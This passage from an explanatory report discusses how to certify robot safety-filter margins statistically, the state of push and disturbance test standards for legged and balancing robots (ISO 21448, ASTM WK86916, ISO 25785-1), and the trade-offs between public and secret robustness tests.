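Z is 1 if the shortfall exceeded the margin (a bad step) and 0 otherwise (a good step). In an example by Trakas and colleagues, α is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, so the score grows by 5% after a good step and shrinks by 45% after a bad one. If the shortfall exceeds the margin at least 10% of the time, the score cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The program can therefore check the score after every step and certify the margin as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if all of them are good.

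A certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some point in the past. To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues assume that the risk has risen by no more than a known amount since then. They also assume that the original large margin covers every disturbance. Under these assumptions, they guarantee with a chosen confidence that the probability of breaking the filter's condition stays within a set limit at every step.

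The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that drove through a corridor with cones and a maze with walls and cones. A random disturbance shifted the robot's position in a random direction. The filter was given the maximum size of the shifts and how quickly their distribution could change, but not how large they usually were.

In the maze, the limit on estimated risk was 30% per step, and confidence ranged from 80% to 97.5% depending on the settings. The estimated risk never exceeded the limit in 200 runs with each version of the method, so the true share of runs that exceed it is probably below 1.5%. With one of the settings, the best version reduced the average margin by 48% and the travel time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds, but it also raised the share of steps that broke the filter's condition from zero to 7.4%.

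The robot can break that condition without hitting a wall. Trakas and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance of leaving the safe region at all, but with the maze settings it is too weak to be useful, because it reaches 100% within 5 to 11 steps of the earliest moment the filter could switch to a smaller margin.

A first kick could violate both assumptions, because it may be larger than the known maximum and it arrives without a gradual rise in risk. A quiet period before the kick would also lead the filter to reduce its margin. To keep the guarantee, an engineer would have to specify in advance how hard people might kick the robot and how suddenly the risk of a kick could rise. The filter would then probably use its largest margin most of the time.

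### The rules as they stand

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers unknown scenarios (ISO, 2022). Engineers use analysis and testing to find unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the design to make them safer. The standard also has a clause on evaluating the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and another on monitoring vehicles after release.

Engineers still need a way to measure the remaining risk, and Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* notes that ISO 21448 describes quantitative methods only in an informative annex. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) proposes treating statistical patterns that the existing model doesn't explain as signs of an unlisted cause. A robot developer could look for such patterns in records of falls.

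ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles. One of its suggestions, deriving an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics, would also be hard to apply to walking robots because they don't yet have a comparable accident record.

The standards organisation ASTM International began work on a disturbance test for legged robots on 22 June 2023. Bowen Weng, the project's technical contact, said the aim was to measure accurately whether a robot can walk without falling over (ASTM, 2023). The project, WK86916, has not yet produced a standard. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* listed no active standards and only one proposal, WK86916. In February 2026, the entry for ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) still showed no ballot.

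ISO is developing a broader safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards don't fully cover these robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

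The project was still a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS, *ISO/WD 25785-1*, 2025). By June 2026, ISO had sent out a committee draft for consultation, an early stage at which the requirements can still change. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists a parallel European version begun in January 2026.

ISO's public summary of the draft doesn't mention pushes or any other disturbance test, so it is unclear whether the standard will require one. The draft covers only workplaces closed to the public, and excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. It addresses significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A shove from a co-worker would probably count as foreseeable, but some disturbances would not. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises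 vehicle safety standards on similar grounds, because they concentrate on specific, identified hazards while driverless vehicles operate in an open world.

### Public tests and secret ones

With a fixed public test, different laboratories can repeat the same measurement, buyers can compare robots, manufacturers know what they have to achieve, and outsiders can check the procedure for mistakes. But developers can also train for the test, as van Marum and colleagues did before the robot Digit passed every pull.

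Fixed tests are also less repeatable than they seem. *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) describes an experiment in which two laboratories ran the same five learning methods on robot arms with set-ups intended to be identical. The results varied by about 20%, and the researchers concluded that "absolute performance numbers on a benchmark task are meaningless". Norton, who chairs the ASTM committee responsible for WK86916, also reports that a standard repeatability test for industrial arms gave inconsistent results on humanoids. To handle the variation in the arm experiment, the laboratories ran each other's methods and compared rankings. For push tests, every laboratory could test a shared reference controller alongside the new one.

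Secret tests are harder to train for, but they require trust in whoever runs them. A manufacturer whose robot fails can't check whether the test was fair, and two robots tested with different secret disturbances are hard to compare. The tests also become less secret over time, because developers learn something about them from every result.

One compromise is to publish the equipment, the range of forces and the scoring rule, then draw the exact pushes at random on the day of the test. Developers could not prepare for a specific sequence, and the confidence limits would apply directly. They could still train on the published range, so a pass would show only that the robot can handle anticipated pushes.

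To learn about unanticipated disturbances, a laboratory could keep a secret pool of disturbance types and draw several at random for each robot. The same arithmetic then applies to types instead of trials. If a robot passes ten randomly drawn types, it may still fail up to 26% of the types in a large pool. To lower that limit to 5%, it would have to pass 59 types, each with enough trials to make the pass reliable. The laboratory would then publish the types it had used so that others could check the results, and would replace those types with new ones. The limit would cover only disturbances that someone had thought to include in the pool, but the robot's developers would not have known which ones.

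The public test is the better minimum requirement for a robot about to work among people, because a robot that falls after an ordinary shove is unsafe whether or not its developers trained it for shoves. A claim that a robot can handle the unexpected also requires test results from the secret pool.
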